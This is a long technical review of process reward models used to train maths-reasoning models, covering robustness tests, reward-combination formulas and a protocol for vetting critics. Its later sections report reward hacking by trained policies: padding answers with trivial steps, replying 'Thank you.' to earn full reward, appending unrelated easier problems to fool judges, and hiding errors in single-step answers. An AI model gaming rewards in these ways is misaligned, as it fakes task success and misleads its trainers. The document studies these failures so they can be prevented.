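Both PRMs almost ignored changes of wording, as they should, but they differed widely on the other edits. Tiwari and colleagues' text, figures and table don't fully agree about which PRM misses what. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalised unrelated questions, with most scores falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's largely failed to detect them. In the table, however, Qwen's scores fall further on average. According to one figure's caption, Qwen's PRM misses invented assumptions, but the table shows a mean drop of 0.78 on them. The text describes some solutions losing all their score and many others losing nothing. If every solution did one or the other, that mean would imply that the PRM missed about a fifth of the invented assumptions. The table does not support a firm ranking of the two PRMs. It is safer to conclude that each missed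 some serious corruptions and that Qwen's was more sensitive to changed numbers.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about style. It edited 4,687 solutions and scored them with five PRMs. The edits inserted steps that only restated earlier ones, reordered whole steps that did not depend on one another, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". None of these edits should affect a PRM's score. The table shows how each one changed the correlation between a PRM's score and whether the final answer was right, followed by the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10%.

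| PRM | Correlation before editing | Restated steps added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | −0.13; 22% | −0.15; 33% | −0.01; 7% |
| Qwen | 0.43 | −0.09; 48% | −0.04; 22% | −0.02; 14% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | −0.05; 12% | −0.12; 30% | −0.02; 10% |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | −0.09; 39% | −0.05; 15% | −0.01; 8% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | +0.06; 2% | +0.01; 1% | 0.00; 3% |

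Adding restated steps raised almost half of the Qwen PRM's scores by more than 10%, although its scores had barely changed when Tiwari and colleagues made steps wordier. Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording within steps without changing their sequence, while Shihab and colleagues changed the number and order of steps. The confident phrases, the only mainly stylistic edit in *EST-PRM*, had little effect on the correlations.

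They also combined step scores differently. Tiwari and colleagues took the lowest step score for Qwen's PRM and the last one for Skywork's. Shihab and colleagues averaged over all the steps. If a solution has $k$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$, the average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

If five steps average 0.60, adding three restatements that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.73. The high scores are reasonable because the restatements are correct. The lowest score would stay the same as long as the additions did not change how the PRM scored the original steps. Much of the Qwen PRM's apparent weakness may therefore come from averaging the scores. A developer should run these tests with the formula that the training code will use, because a PRM that is safe under one formula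 can reward padding under another.

Two details of *EST-PRM* make its figures look somewhat worse than they are. A rise from 0.20 to 0.23 counts as more than 10%, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.98 does not, so small changes in the scores of bad solutions count heavily. Also, people who checked a sample judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions invalid. *EST-PRM* removed only about 6% of all its solutions, for any reason, so some invalid reorderings probably remained, and a PRM would be right to score those differently. Neither detail is enough to explain why the Math-Shepherd PRM lost more than a third of its correlation when steps were reordered. By comparison, a small Llama model that judged each solution as a whole lost almost none under any of the edits.

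### Checking that a solution hangs together

The edits with unrelated or missing questions raise the possibility that a PRM mainly checks whether a text is consistent, not whether its conclusion follows from the problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this by editing the question in three ways and scoring the results with three PRMs and one model that scores whole solutions. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Attaching the wrong question changed them more, and changing the numbers could change them most, especially on school problems.

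The effect also appeared when the reward models picked answers. A small Llama model solved 24.8% of problems on average by itself, and 33.0% when a PRM chose the best of its eight attempts. When the PRM couldn't see the question, the model still solved 31.1%, so about three quarters of the gain remained. When the PRM was given the wrong question, the average fell to 23.2%, lower than with no selection.

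Xu and colleagues infer that reward models don't really need to understand the problem, which goes a little further than the evidence. A solution usually repeats most of the question. The cycling solution contains 16, 64 and 40, and a reader could reconstruct the problem from it fairly well. A wrong question also hurts the PRMs' performance, which shows that they do use the question when they have one. "Consistency" is still a fair description of what they check, and that should worry anyone who hopes to discourage miracle steps. A correct value with no derivation is consistent with the question and with everything that comes after it, so a critic has to detect that the derivation is missing.

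Xu and colleagues also deleted working while keeping the result. Leaving only the final answer changed the scores more than any other cut, but they measured only the size of the changes, not whether scores rose or fell. When they deleted the first half of each solution, the PRM's picks from the small Llama model's eight attempts were still right 30.8% of the time, about two points lower than with full solutions. These cuts are crude, and a miracle step can appear in a solution that otherwise looks complete. A developer can test that case by deleting only the steps that establish one value and keeping the value.

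### What an optimiser adds

People chose all these edits by guessing where a critic might be weak, but an optimiser can search for weaknesses without such guesses. Tiwari and colleagues used one to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search succeeded with a small Skywork PRM, while Qwen's PRM resisted it. Qwen's PRM still failed as a reward when they trained a policy on its scores, so its resistance to the search did not show that it was safe to train on.

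The search could only add text to existing solutions, and it looked for additions that would work on several solutions at once. A policy in training can change everything it writes, including how much it attempts. Withstanding this search is therefore weak evidence that a critic will withstand other kinds of attack.

Larger test sets don't solve the problem either. If a critic makes no mistakes on 1,000 independent test solutions, its true error rate on solutions of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A rare error can matter a lot once a policy moves towards it, as the earlier example of one overrated step in 10,000 showed. The policy can also write things that never appeared in the test set. So tests on fixed text can rule a critic out but can't show that it is safe to train on, because only training a policy on the critic shows how a policy will respond to it.

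### A protocol

The tests on fixed text are still worth doing first, because they take little compute and can rule out a critic without a training run.

1. Sample solutions from the policy that will be trained, on its own training problems. Have people mark the first wrong step in about 200 right-answer solutions that contain one, and confirm about 200 that are fully sound. With 200 of each, the two error rates are accurate to within about seven percentage points. Report them separately, and reject a critic of soundness that approves most of the flawed solutions. For a critic that predicts success, compare its scores with fresh completions instead.
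2. Take sound solutions that the critic scores highly, since a low score has little room to fall. Reword them, add restatements, reorder independent steps and insert confident phrases. Then change the question's numbers, insert a false assumption, and delete a derivation while keeping its result. Combine the step scores exactly as the training code will.
3. Score some degenerate replies, such as a bare answer, a solution repeated twice and a few polite sentences with no mathematics in them. A critic that only looks for errors has nothing to object to in a reply that claims nothing.
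4. Train a small policy on the critic for a few hundred updates, and train a second copy on outcome rewards alone, with the same problems and the same number of rollouts. At regular intervals, test both on problems held out from training whose true answers are known, and record the critic's average score alongside the accuracy.

The trial has to be long enough for a bias to show. By the earlier calculation, 200 updates of 64 rollouts can expose a bias of 0.01 on a common behaviour, but a smaller bias, or a behaviour that starts out rare, would take longer. The held-out set also needs to be large. With 500 problems and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a one-point drop could easily be chance.

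If the critic's score keeps rising while accuracy on the held-out problems stalls or falls behind the outcome-only copy, the developer should reject the critic or change how training uses its scores. The held-out problems should be newly written where possible, so the policy can't answer them from memory. Accuracy also counts solutions that reach the right answer through unsound steps, so people should read a sample of right-answer solutions from both copies without knowing which copy wrote them.

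## Combining the critic's scores with the outcome

A trial run can fail even with a good critic, because the result depends heavily on how the training code turns step scores into a reward. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to one problem. A has sound reasoning and the right answer. B contains six trivial but correct statements, followed by a wrong step and a wrong answer. C is a single empty remark with no answer. D reaches the right answer through an unsound inference.

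| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| B | wrong | 0.95 six times, then 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| C | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | right | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |

The critic makes no mistakes here. It gives low scores to B's error and D's jump, and C's remark contains nothing false. Yet A does not rank first in any of the last three columns.

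### Summing, averaging and taking the worst step

Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards along a rollout, so the obvious rule is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t + w\,o,$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the outcome. With $w = 1$, A gets 3.4 and B still gets 6.0. A larger weight only postpones the problem. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a weight of 5, which would put A ahead by 7.4 to 6.0. But two more trivial steps would bring B to 7.9.

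In their experiments, a small Qwen model solved 24.9% of the problems in a standard maths test before training and 30.6% after training on outcomes alone. When they added summed step scores, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the data, because it had learned to pad its answers. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Cheng and colleagues saw training with summed scores collapse even sooner, at update 25. By update 80, their model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training.

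Taking the mean removes the reward for length, and since a mean of such scores can't exceed 1, the outcome can outweigh it. A common mixture is

$$R = \lambda\,\bar r + (1-\lambda)\,o,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean step score. If $\lambda$ is below one half, every right solution beats every wrong one. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the four solutions get 0.92, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.87, which is a sensible order.

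The evidence on whether combining the critic's scores with the outcome helps is mixed. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the combination did worse than GRPO with all three models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points averaged over eight tests. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the mean score to the outcome did better than GRPO on 500 maths problems, by 64.0% to 61.2% with a small model and 71.0% to 69.8% with a larger one. Both papers used the same Qwen PRM but trained different policies. Gains this small on 500 problems could be chance. The evidence against the combination is somewhat stronger, because it comes from more tests and 16 attempts at each question.

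Cheng and colleagues' own method, PURE, trains on the lowest step score, which often decides the ranking when a PRM picks among finished solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return credited to step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the code multiplies each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_t/T}$ and then adds up the results as usual. At the temperature PURE uses, $T = 0.1$, A's total is 0.74 and B's is 0.31, close to their true minima.

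Padding now earns B nothing, but by the critic's scores alone, C comes first and D last. Adding 1 for a right answer gives A 1.7, B 0.3, C 0.95 and D 1.2, which puts both right solutions on top. Trying still isn't worthwhile on a hard problem, though. If an attempt turns out like A with probability $p$ and like B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.3 + 1.4p$, which exceeds C's 0.95 only if $p$ is above 46%.

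Cheng and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on about 8,000 problems and averaged its accuracy over five tests. It scored 49.3 with the PRM alone, 48.3 with true answers alone, and 53.3 with the PRM on every problem and true answers on a random tenth of them. The PRM runs needed about 30% as many updates as outcome training to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

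Almost all of the rise to 53.3 comes from one competition test, AMC 2023, where the score went from 60.0 to 82.5, a difference of nine questions out of 40. On the other four tests, the averages are 45.4 for the PRM alone, 45.3 for true answers and 46.0 for both. The combination also did best with the two other models trained, by two to three points, so some of the gain is probably real. But the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours the PRM alone, because its true accuracy later fell sharply while its measured reward rose. Training stayed stable in the run with a tenth of the true answers. This seems to me the more useful result, since 800 known answers are often much easier to get than 8,000.

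The choice of baseline can also affect how many steps solutions have. PURE subtracts an average over tokens. If the code instead subtracts the average step score once per step, a solution's total falls with every step it contains, so training favours solutions with very few steps.

### Paying only penalties, or only differences

Gao and colleagues repaired the summing rule in two ways. Their first repair, Clip, replaces each score with

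$$\min(r_t - \eta,\ 0),$$

so a step that scores above the threshold $\eta$ earns nothing and a step below it costs something. With $\eta = 0.7$, A and C lose nothing, B loses 0.4 and D loses 0.5. If a right answer is worth 1, the totals are 1.0, −0.4, 0 and 0.5. Trivial steps no longer pay, and the sound solution beats the shortcut.

The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets only the outcome, so the step before it keeps its full score. In the sum, every score except the first step's cancels, leaving that score plus the outcome. A and D therefore tie at 0.9 plus the outcome, B gets 0.95 and C gets 0.

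That tie is misleading, because training doesn't credit a step with the rewards that came before it. From the second step onward, A's rewards total 0.8 plus the outcome, and D's total 0.2 plus the outcome. The amount that would cancel the second step's score is part of the first step's reward, so it doesn't affect the second step's update. In effect, Delta trains every step except the last on its own score plus the outcome. This discourages D's jump, but it also rewards any step that the critic overrates.

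With the same small Qwen model, both repairs stopped the collapse. Clip reached 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for outcomes alone. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the figures were 28.4%, 28.0% and 28.2%, compared with 27.1%. Changing the formula made the same PRM slightly helpful, when it had previously cut accuracy to 11.2%.

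### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A small change to Delta removes the critic's influence on which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the underlying result in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Give every state $s$, here the question and the solution so far, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. Then pay each step the change in potential:

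$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Along a solution of $n$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t = \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Every solution to a problem starts from the same state, so $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for all of them. If the code also sets the potential of every finished solution to zero, the step rewards add the same constant to every total. They therefore don't change how the outcome ranks solutions or policies, however wrong the critic is. With discounting, the step reward becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and the intermediate potentials still cancel.

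If the potential is the latest step's score, set to zero at the start and the end, A's step rewards are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.8, and D's are 0.9, −0.7 and −0.2. Both sum to zero. Without the reset at the end, the rewards would sum to the last score, which is 0.7 for A, 0.9 for D and 0.95 for C, so the shortcut would get a higher total than the sound solution.

From step $t$ onward, the rewards now add up to the outcome minus $\Phi(s_t)$. As in the earlier advantage formula at $\lambda = 1$, errors in the subtracted term don't push the policy towards any particular step on average. Delta lacks this property because it gives its differences as rewards one step too early. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's estimates affect individual updates until the value network learns to offset them.

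Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two methods of this family to step scores. The first subtracts the solution's own mean from each score:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

The adjusted scores of any solution add up to zero. The second method uses the critic's total for the solution, $S$. Let $M$ be the highest total among right solutions. The method raises $S$ to $1 + M$ for every right solution and caps it slightly below $1 + M$ for wrong ones. In the example, $M$ is 2.4, so A and D both end on 3.4, and B stays just below that however many trivial steps it contains.

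They tested these methods on about 84,000 recorded solutions to 5,750 questions, with every step labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total reward. A wrong solution with the highest total counted as an error, as did a right solution with a lower total.

| Step reward | Wrong solution ranked best | Right solution not ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| Raw step labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
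| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Mean subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Top-up and cap | 0 | 0 |

The 44.8% is high partly because of how the test works. Each question has about 15 solutions and raw totals seldom tie, so most correct solutions must rank below another solution, often a correct one. The share of top-ranked solutions with wrong answers is more informative. It was 30% under raw labels (3.2 out of 10.6) and 21% under Delta. The two zeros follow from the proofs, so they mainly confirm that the formulas work as intended. Forbes and colleagues analysed a dataset, and their extended abstract reports no training run.

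Their test also counts ranking D below A as an error. That is correct for a developer who cares only about right answers, but if the developer wants sound reasoning, the critic is supposed to rank D below A.

Subtracting the mean also raises a practical difficulty. If the code gives every token its rollout's total, as basic GRPO does, the step scores cancel out and training is the same as without a critic. If it credits each step only with later rewards, the scores do affect training, but the proof doesn't cover that effect because the mean depends on steps the policy hasn't written yet. D's last step would get a bonus of 0.23 and A's would get −0.10, although the two solutions tie overall.

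### Using the critic only where the outcome gives no direction

Another way to keep the critic from overriding the outcome is to use it only when outcomes can't rank the solutions. *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM only when every rollout fails, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero. Each step then receives the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised over all the steps in the group.

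In the group of four, A and D would get +1, and B and C −1, whatever the critic's scores. If the policy had written only B and C, the critic's scores would determine the advantages. The sums for B's steps run from 6.0 down to 0.3, and C's is 0.95. B's first step would get about +1.6 and C's remark −1.0, so the old preference for padding returns in these groups. The paper proves that advantages don't change if all the sums rise by the same amount, but this doesn't rule out a reward for length. A PRM that overrates every step by 0.1 raises the first sum of a seven-step solution by 0.7 and that of a one-step solution by 0.1.

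Such groups aren't rare. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and 82.9% in a harder one. Averaged over the paper's six tests, the gate made a large difference to this model:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| GRPO with corrected normalisation | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
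| Product of step scores, with gate | 26.7 |
| *VeriGate*'s step credit, no gate | 21.7 |
| *VeriGate*'s step credit, with gate | 27.8 |

The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. In absolute terms, the small model gained 3.0 points over GRPO and a seven-billion-parameter model gained 1.6. More than two thirds of the small model's gain came from a single test, and correcting GRPO's formula without adding a critic produced 1.8 of the 3.0 points. The evidence that the gate works as a safeguard is much clearer than the evidence that the critic helps the model learn.

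Liu and colleagues also use the critic only on failed solutions, but they use it on every one. Their method, VPPO, finds the first step that the critic scores below 0.8. Tokens before that step get a reward of 0.5, the rest of the failed solution gets 0, and correct solutions get 1 throughout. The code then subtracts the group's average. If all steps are equally long, A and D get +0.27, B's six correct steps get −0.23, and its wrong step gets −0.73. Outcomes alone would have given all seven of B's steps −0.50. For models that already follow instructions well, VPPO sets any negative value before the error to zero.

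This deals with the correct steps that outcome training penalises, which are the other half of the step count by Xie and colleagues. In 3,000 failed rollouts, Liu and colleagues found that 88% began with at least one correct step, and that on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. On 30 competition questions, they also had the model continue from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts. At least one continuation succeeded on each of eight questions that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 32 continuations from each of 32 beginnings give the model about a thousand more attempts at each question.

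VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points with the three models, averaged over eight tests, and added only about 10% to the time per update. The rewarded part has to stop some way short of the error, because rewarding everything before the error led the policy to split its work into more steps. VPPO also still slightly reinforces C when every answer in the group is wrong, because the critic finds no error in C and the whole remark counts as a correct beginning.

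Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a critic's score to every solution but first subtract the average among the wrong ones:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If $S_i$ is the mean step score, B gets $-0.05\lambda$ and C $+0.05\lambda$, while A gets $+0.80\lambda$ and D $+0.67\lambda$. Wrong solutions as a group get no net bonus for sounding good, and A stays slightly ahead of D. Subtracting the average mainly helps by removing an equal bonus for all wrong solutions, which would make wrong answers more likely. The paper therefore can't be right that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the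 method reached 74.9% on 500 maths problems, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only method that used twice as many rollouts.

### Giving the step scores a term of their own

SRaR, the rubric method that Xie and colleagues developed after their step count, scores every step in every solution and keeps the result apart from the outcome:

$$\hat A_{i,k} = \frac{o_i - \mu_o}{\sigma_o} + \frac{d_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

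Here $d_{i,k}$ is the number of rubric points that step $k$ of solution $i$ earned, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for step $k$ across the group. (The actual outcome term also includes a small reward for correct formatting.) If we use the critic's scores in place of rubric points, the second term gives the second steps of A, B and D +0.46, +0.93 and −1.39. Adding the outcome gives +1.46, −0.07 and −0.39. D's jump becomes less likely even though the answer was right, as a critic of soundness is meant to ensure. But the critic's score also cancels almost all of the outcome penalty on B's trivial second step.

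With an eight-billion-parameter model, SRaR averaged 72.5 over six benchmarks. Merging rubric and outcome into one number before normalising gave 72.1, so keeping them apart made little difference. Normalising the step scores across the group mattered far more, since the average fell to 56.8 without it.

Xie and colleagues write that no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, but their formula doesn't support this, because it adds the rubric term directly to the advantage. If only one rollout in eight earns a rubric point at step 2, that step gets +2.65. If that rollout's answer is wrong and half the answers in the group are right, the outcome term is −1, so the step still ends up with +1.65. The comparison between steps is also rough, because the second step of one solution may do quite different work from the second step of another. Rahman and colleagues raise this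 difficulty about such methods in general.

PRPO compares each score with a fixed standard instead of the group. It subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.289, the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, then adds the outcome minus the group's average outcome. The step term ranges from −1.73 to +1.73, while the outcome can shift a score by at most 1. In the example, C's empty remark gets +1.06 even though C has no answer. PRPO still beat GRPO on the 500 maths problems, by 64.4% to 61.2% with the small model and 72.0% to 69.8% with the larger one. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the code divided solutions. PRPO normally cuts where the model is least certain of the next token. With the small model, accuracy fell to 29.8% when the code cut solutions into equal parts and to 2.4% when it cut them at random.

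Rahman and colleagues tried four formulas without using true answers. Their critic marks each step as correct or wrong and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and that verdict replaces the outcome. They averaged accuracy over three competition-style tests.

| Rule | How it uses the critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Every token gets the advantage from the verdict | 41.1 |
| Step share added | Reward is 0.4 × share of correct steps + 0.6 × verdict | lowest of the four |
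| Selective | Keeps the verdict's advantage only on steps whose mark agrees with its sign | 44.0 |
| Global | 0.8 × verdict advantage + 0.2 × sum of normalised marks from this step on | 41.2 |
| True answers, no critic | Ordinary GRPO | 38 |

Suppose the critic passes A and fails the other three. The verdict gives A +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The selective rule leaves A's steps at +1.73, penalises only B's last step and D's jump, and sets everything else to zero, including C's remark. If the critic's marks are right, this is very close to what a developer would want from a critic of soundness.

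The differences between the rules are small, and two of the three tests have 30 questions each, so one question can move the average by about a point. The kind of critic made a bigger difference. The verdict-only rule reached 41.1 with a critic that wrote out its reasons and 34.0 with one that gave only marks. The selective and global rules also needed a penalty linked to the number of steps, because without it the policy exploited the way those rules count steps.

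### What it costs to rank a sound solution above a shortcut

The table below gives the total reward of each solution when a right answer is worth 1.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.4 | 6.0 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 1.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.67 |
| Minimum | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Clip at 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.9 |
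| Change in potential | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reward shaping that can't change the best policy must give A and D the same total reward, so it can't discourage D's shortcut. Any rule that ranks A above D changes the objective, and the new objective rewards the policy for the critic's mistaken scores as much as for its correct ones.

How much accuracy this can cost depends on the size of the critic's term. Suppose the critic can add between 0 and $\beta$ to the reward of any solution, and the most accurate policy possible gets a share $p^*$ of answers right. The policy with the highest combined reward must then have an accuracy of at least

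$$p^* - \beta,$$

because otherwise the most accurate policy would beat it even with no bonus. A mean score with a weight of 0.1 can therefore cost at most ten percentage points, however bad the critic is. With a weight of 1 the limit is worthless, which is why C could beat an honest attempt under the minimum rule. Summed scores have no limit at all, because the critic's term grows with every step.

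If a rule only subtracts penalties from the outcome reward, the loss in accuracy is at most the average penalty that the most accurate policy would receive. Overrated steps can't raise the reward above that of a solution with no penalties, so false alarms are the main danger to accuracy. They add up in long solutions. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of steps and subtracts 0.5 for each, a sound 30-step solution would lose 0.75 on average, which would create an incentive for shorter solutions.

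A small $\beta$ also limits what the critic can achieve. Suppose a shortcut gets 90% of answers right with a mean score of 0.2, and a sound method gets 80% right with a mean score of 0.9. The sound method earns more reward only if $\beta$ is above 0.14. A developer who wants sound reasoning may accept the lower accuracy. But the same $\beta$ would also favor an unsound method with the same accuracy if the critic overrated it at 0.9, and the developer would then lose ten points of accuracy without getting sounder reasoning. So $\beta$ should reflect how much accuracy the developer would give up for sounder reasoning, and how accurate the critic's scores were in testing.

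The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only the best policy, which real training stops long before reaching. During training, the critic can still affect which solutions the policy learns first, especially with a $\lambda$ below 1. Normalising each step's reward separately breaks the cancellation, and so does failing to reset the potential when a solution hits the length limit. On problems that the policy never solves, every attempt gets the same total reward, so the shaped reward does not favour any attempt in the long run.

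An early push could still have lasting effects when two kinds of solution are equally accurate. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that outcome training tends to spread whichever correct style is already most common. A soundness critic used as a potential might therefore help A become common before D does, without changing the objective. None of these experiments tested that idea, and the same mechanism could just as easily entrench a style that the critic scores too highly. The reward also wouldn't keep the policy on A afterwards, because further training will favour the shortcut if it gets even slightly more answers right.

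## What models learn to exploit, and how it shows during training

When a critic's scores can change which policy earns the most reward, training tends to produce text that the critic overrates. Published examples range from an answer with more than 140 steps to one that said only "Thank you." Some rewards gave credit for correct text that added nothing, while others favoured answers with too little content to contain a mistake. In the cases that are hardest to spot, the policy learned to write answers that looked like careful work.

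### Padding and repetition

A critic that checks steps for soundness can reward needless ones, because a needless step usually isn't wrong. Gao and colleagues saw this in the run where they added summed PRM scores to the outcome reward and accuracy fell to 11.2%. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and then continued with single words and an emoji. The rewards for the whole response totaled 146. The reward was at most 1 for each step and 5 for a right answer, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

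The PRM gave low scores to the end of this answer: 0.20 for the emoji, and 0.12 and 0.13 for steps containing "ready" and "nothing". But the scores were summed, so any step that scored above zero raised the total, including these. The number of steps and the length of answers both rose sharply during the run, and both are easy to log.

Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies on answers they had padded by adding nonsense steps to a correct solution or repeating parts of it. With a fixed penalty per step, padded answers could still earn more than the original. Dividing the reward by length also failed when they repeated the last sentence often enough.

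Averaging the scores weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. When Rahman and colleagues added the share of correct steps, weighted at 40%, to the critic's verdict, the policy learned to split its work into more steps. On one number-theory problem, it used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the later one used separate steps to introduce the notation and restate the conditions.

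If a solution contains one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. GRPO can greatly amplify this difference. If every solution in a group passes the verdict and has one wrong step, and half have 19 steps and half have 39, the 0.011 is the only difference in reward within the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the longer solutions an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1.

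Rahman and colleagues tested the selective rule, which keeps the verdict's advantage only on steps whose mark agrees with the verdict. When they ran it without a penalty on the number of steps, it led to solutions with even more steps. The critic was bad at judging long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the rule had little to filter.

The same study found another exploit when the reward was only the critic's final verdict, with no step scores, and the answer format was unrestricted. The policy learned to attempt the problem, give an answer and then append an easier problem that it could solve. When asked how many minutes a walk takes, it gave the walker's speed, 2.5, and then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The right answer was 204, but the critic gave full reward. With critics that check every step before giving a verdict, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to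 100 updates and test accuracy fell to almost zero. With a critic that gave only a verdict, training went smoothly until about update 400 and then collapsed. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by rewarding only replies with one answer section, one boxed result and nothing after the answer.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour under a different kind of judge, which scored whole answers rather than steps. The judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, was given the problem, a reference solution and the policy's answer, and scored the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a rubric. When this score was the only reward in GRPO, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on olympiad problems rose to 44.0% over the first 300 updates. Its answers then grew rapidly longer, and accuracy fell to 29.6% by about update 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 updates, while the reward climbed towards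 its maximum.

After the collapse, the team sampled three answers to a hard divisibility problem. All three started sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens they switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. They averaged 3,072 tokens, about twice the length of answers from a policy trained on outcomes, which solved the problem all three times. On an easier problem, the collapsed policy still got all three answers right but used about three times as many tokens as the outcome-trained policy. A held-out test of easy problems could therefore miss a collapse like this.

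The judge's scores matched the majority view of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 answers from the untrained model. That is good by ordinary standards, but it was measured before the model learned to change the subject.

### Saying little

When the reward depends on the worst step, a policy can raise its reward by writing fewer steps that might be wrong. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. In one run, the reward was the lowest step score from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. Within 100 updates, the reward had reached 1.0 and accuracy had fallen to 0%. The policy had settled on a single reply: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Like solution C, the empty remark in the comparison of reward rules, this reply contains nothing for a PRM to mark wrong.

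Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness much later in training. With the minimum rule and no true answers, their seven-billion-parameter policy improved until around update 270. Accuracy then fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising, because the policy had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They explain that the PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so its score for "Thank you." cannot depend on whether a solution follows. All their runs with the PRM alone had this problem, and they consider it unavoidable with PRMs of this design. Giving zero reward to any reply without a final answer would rule out the bare "Thank you.", though the policy might then learn to add a guess.

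A policy can also limit what the critic scores by writing a full solution as a single step. In Cheng and colleagues' code, a blank line marks the start of a new step. When they used a baseline that penalised extra steps, the policy stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM gave one score to the entire solution. In one such solution, the policy had to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It placed the corners at points that don't fit those lengths and got √545 instead of 30. A PRM that scored each step separately could have given a low score to the step with the wrong coordinates.

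The global rule that Rahman and colleagues tested had the same effect for a different reason. It gives each correct step a mark of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then normalises the marks over all the steps in the group. Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with five steps and one with a single step. Each of the five steps gets a mark of 0.2 and the single step gets 1, so the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.30. Each step is then credited with the sum of its own normalised mark and those of all later steps in its solution, which is +2.24 for the one-step solution and −2.24 for the first step of the five-step solution. Without a penalty to offset this, the policy learned to put whole solutions inside one step. The critic makes no mistake in this example, so a more accurate critic would not remove the incentive.

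### Looking careful

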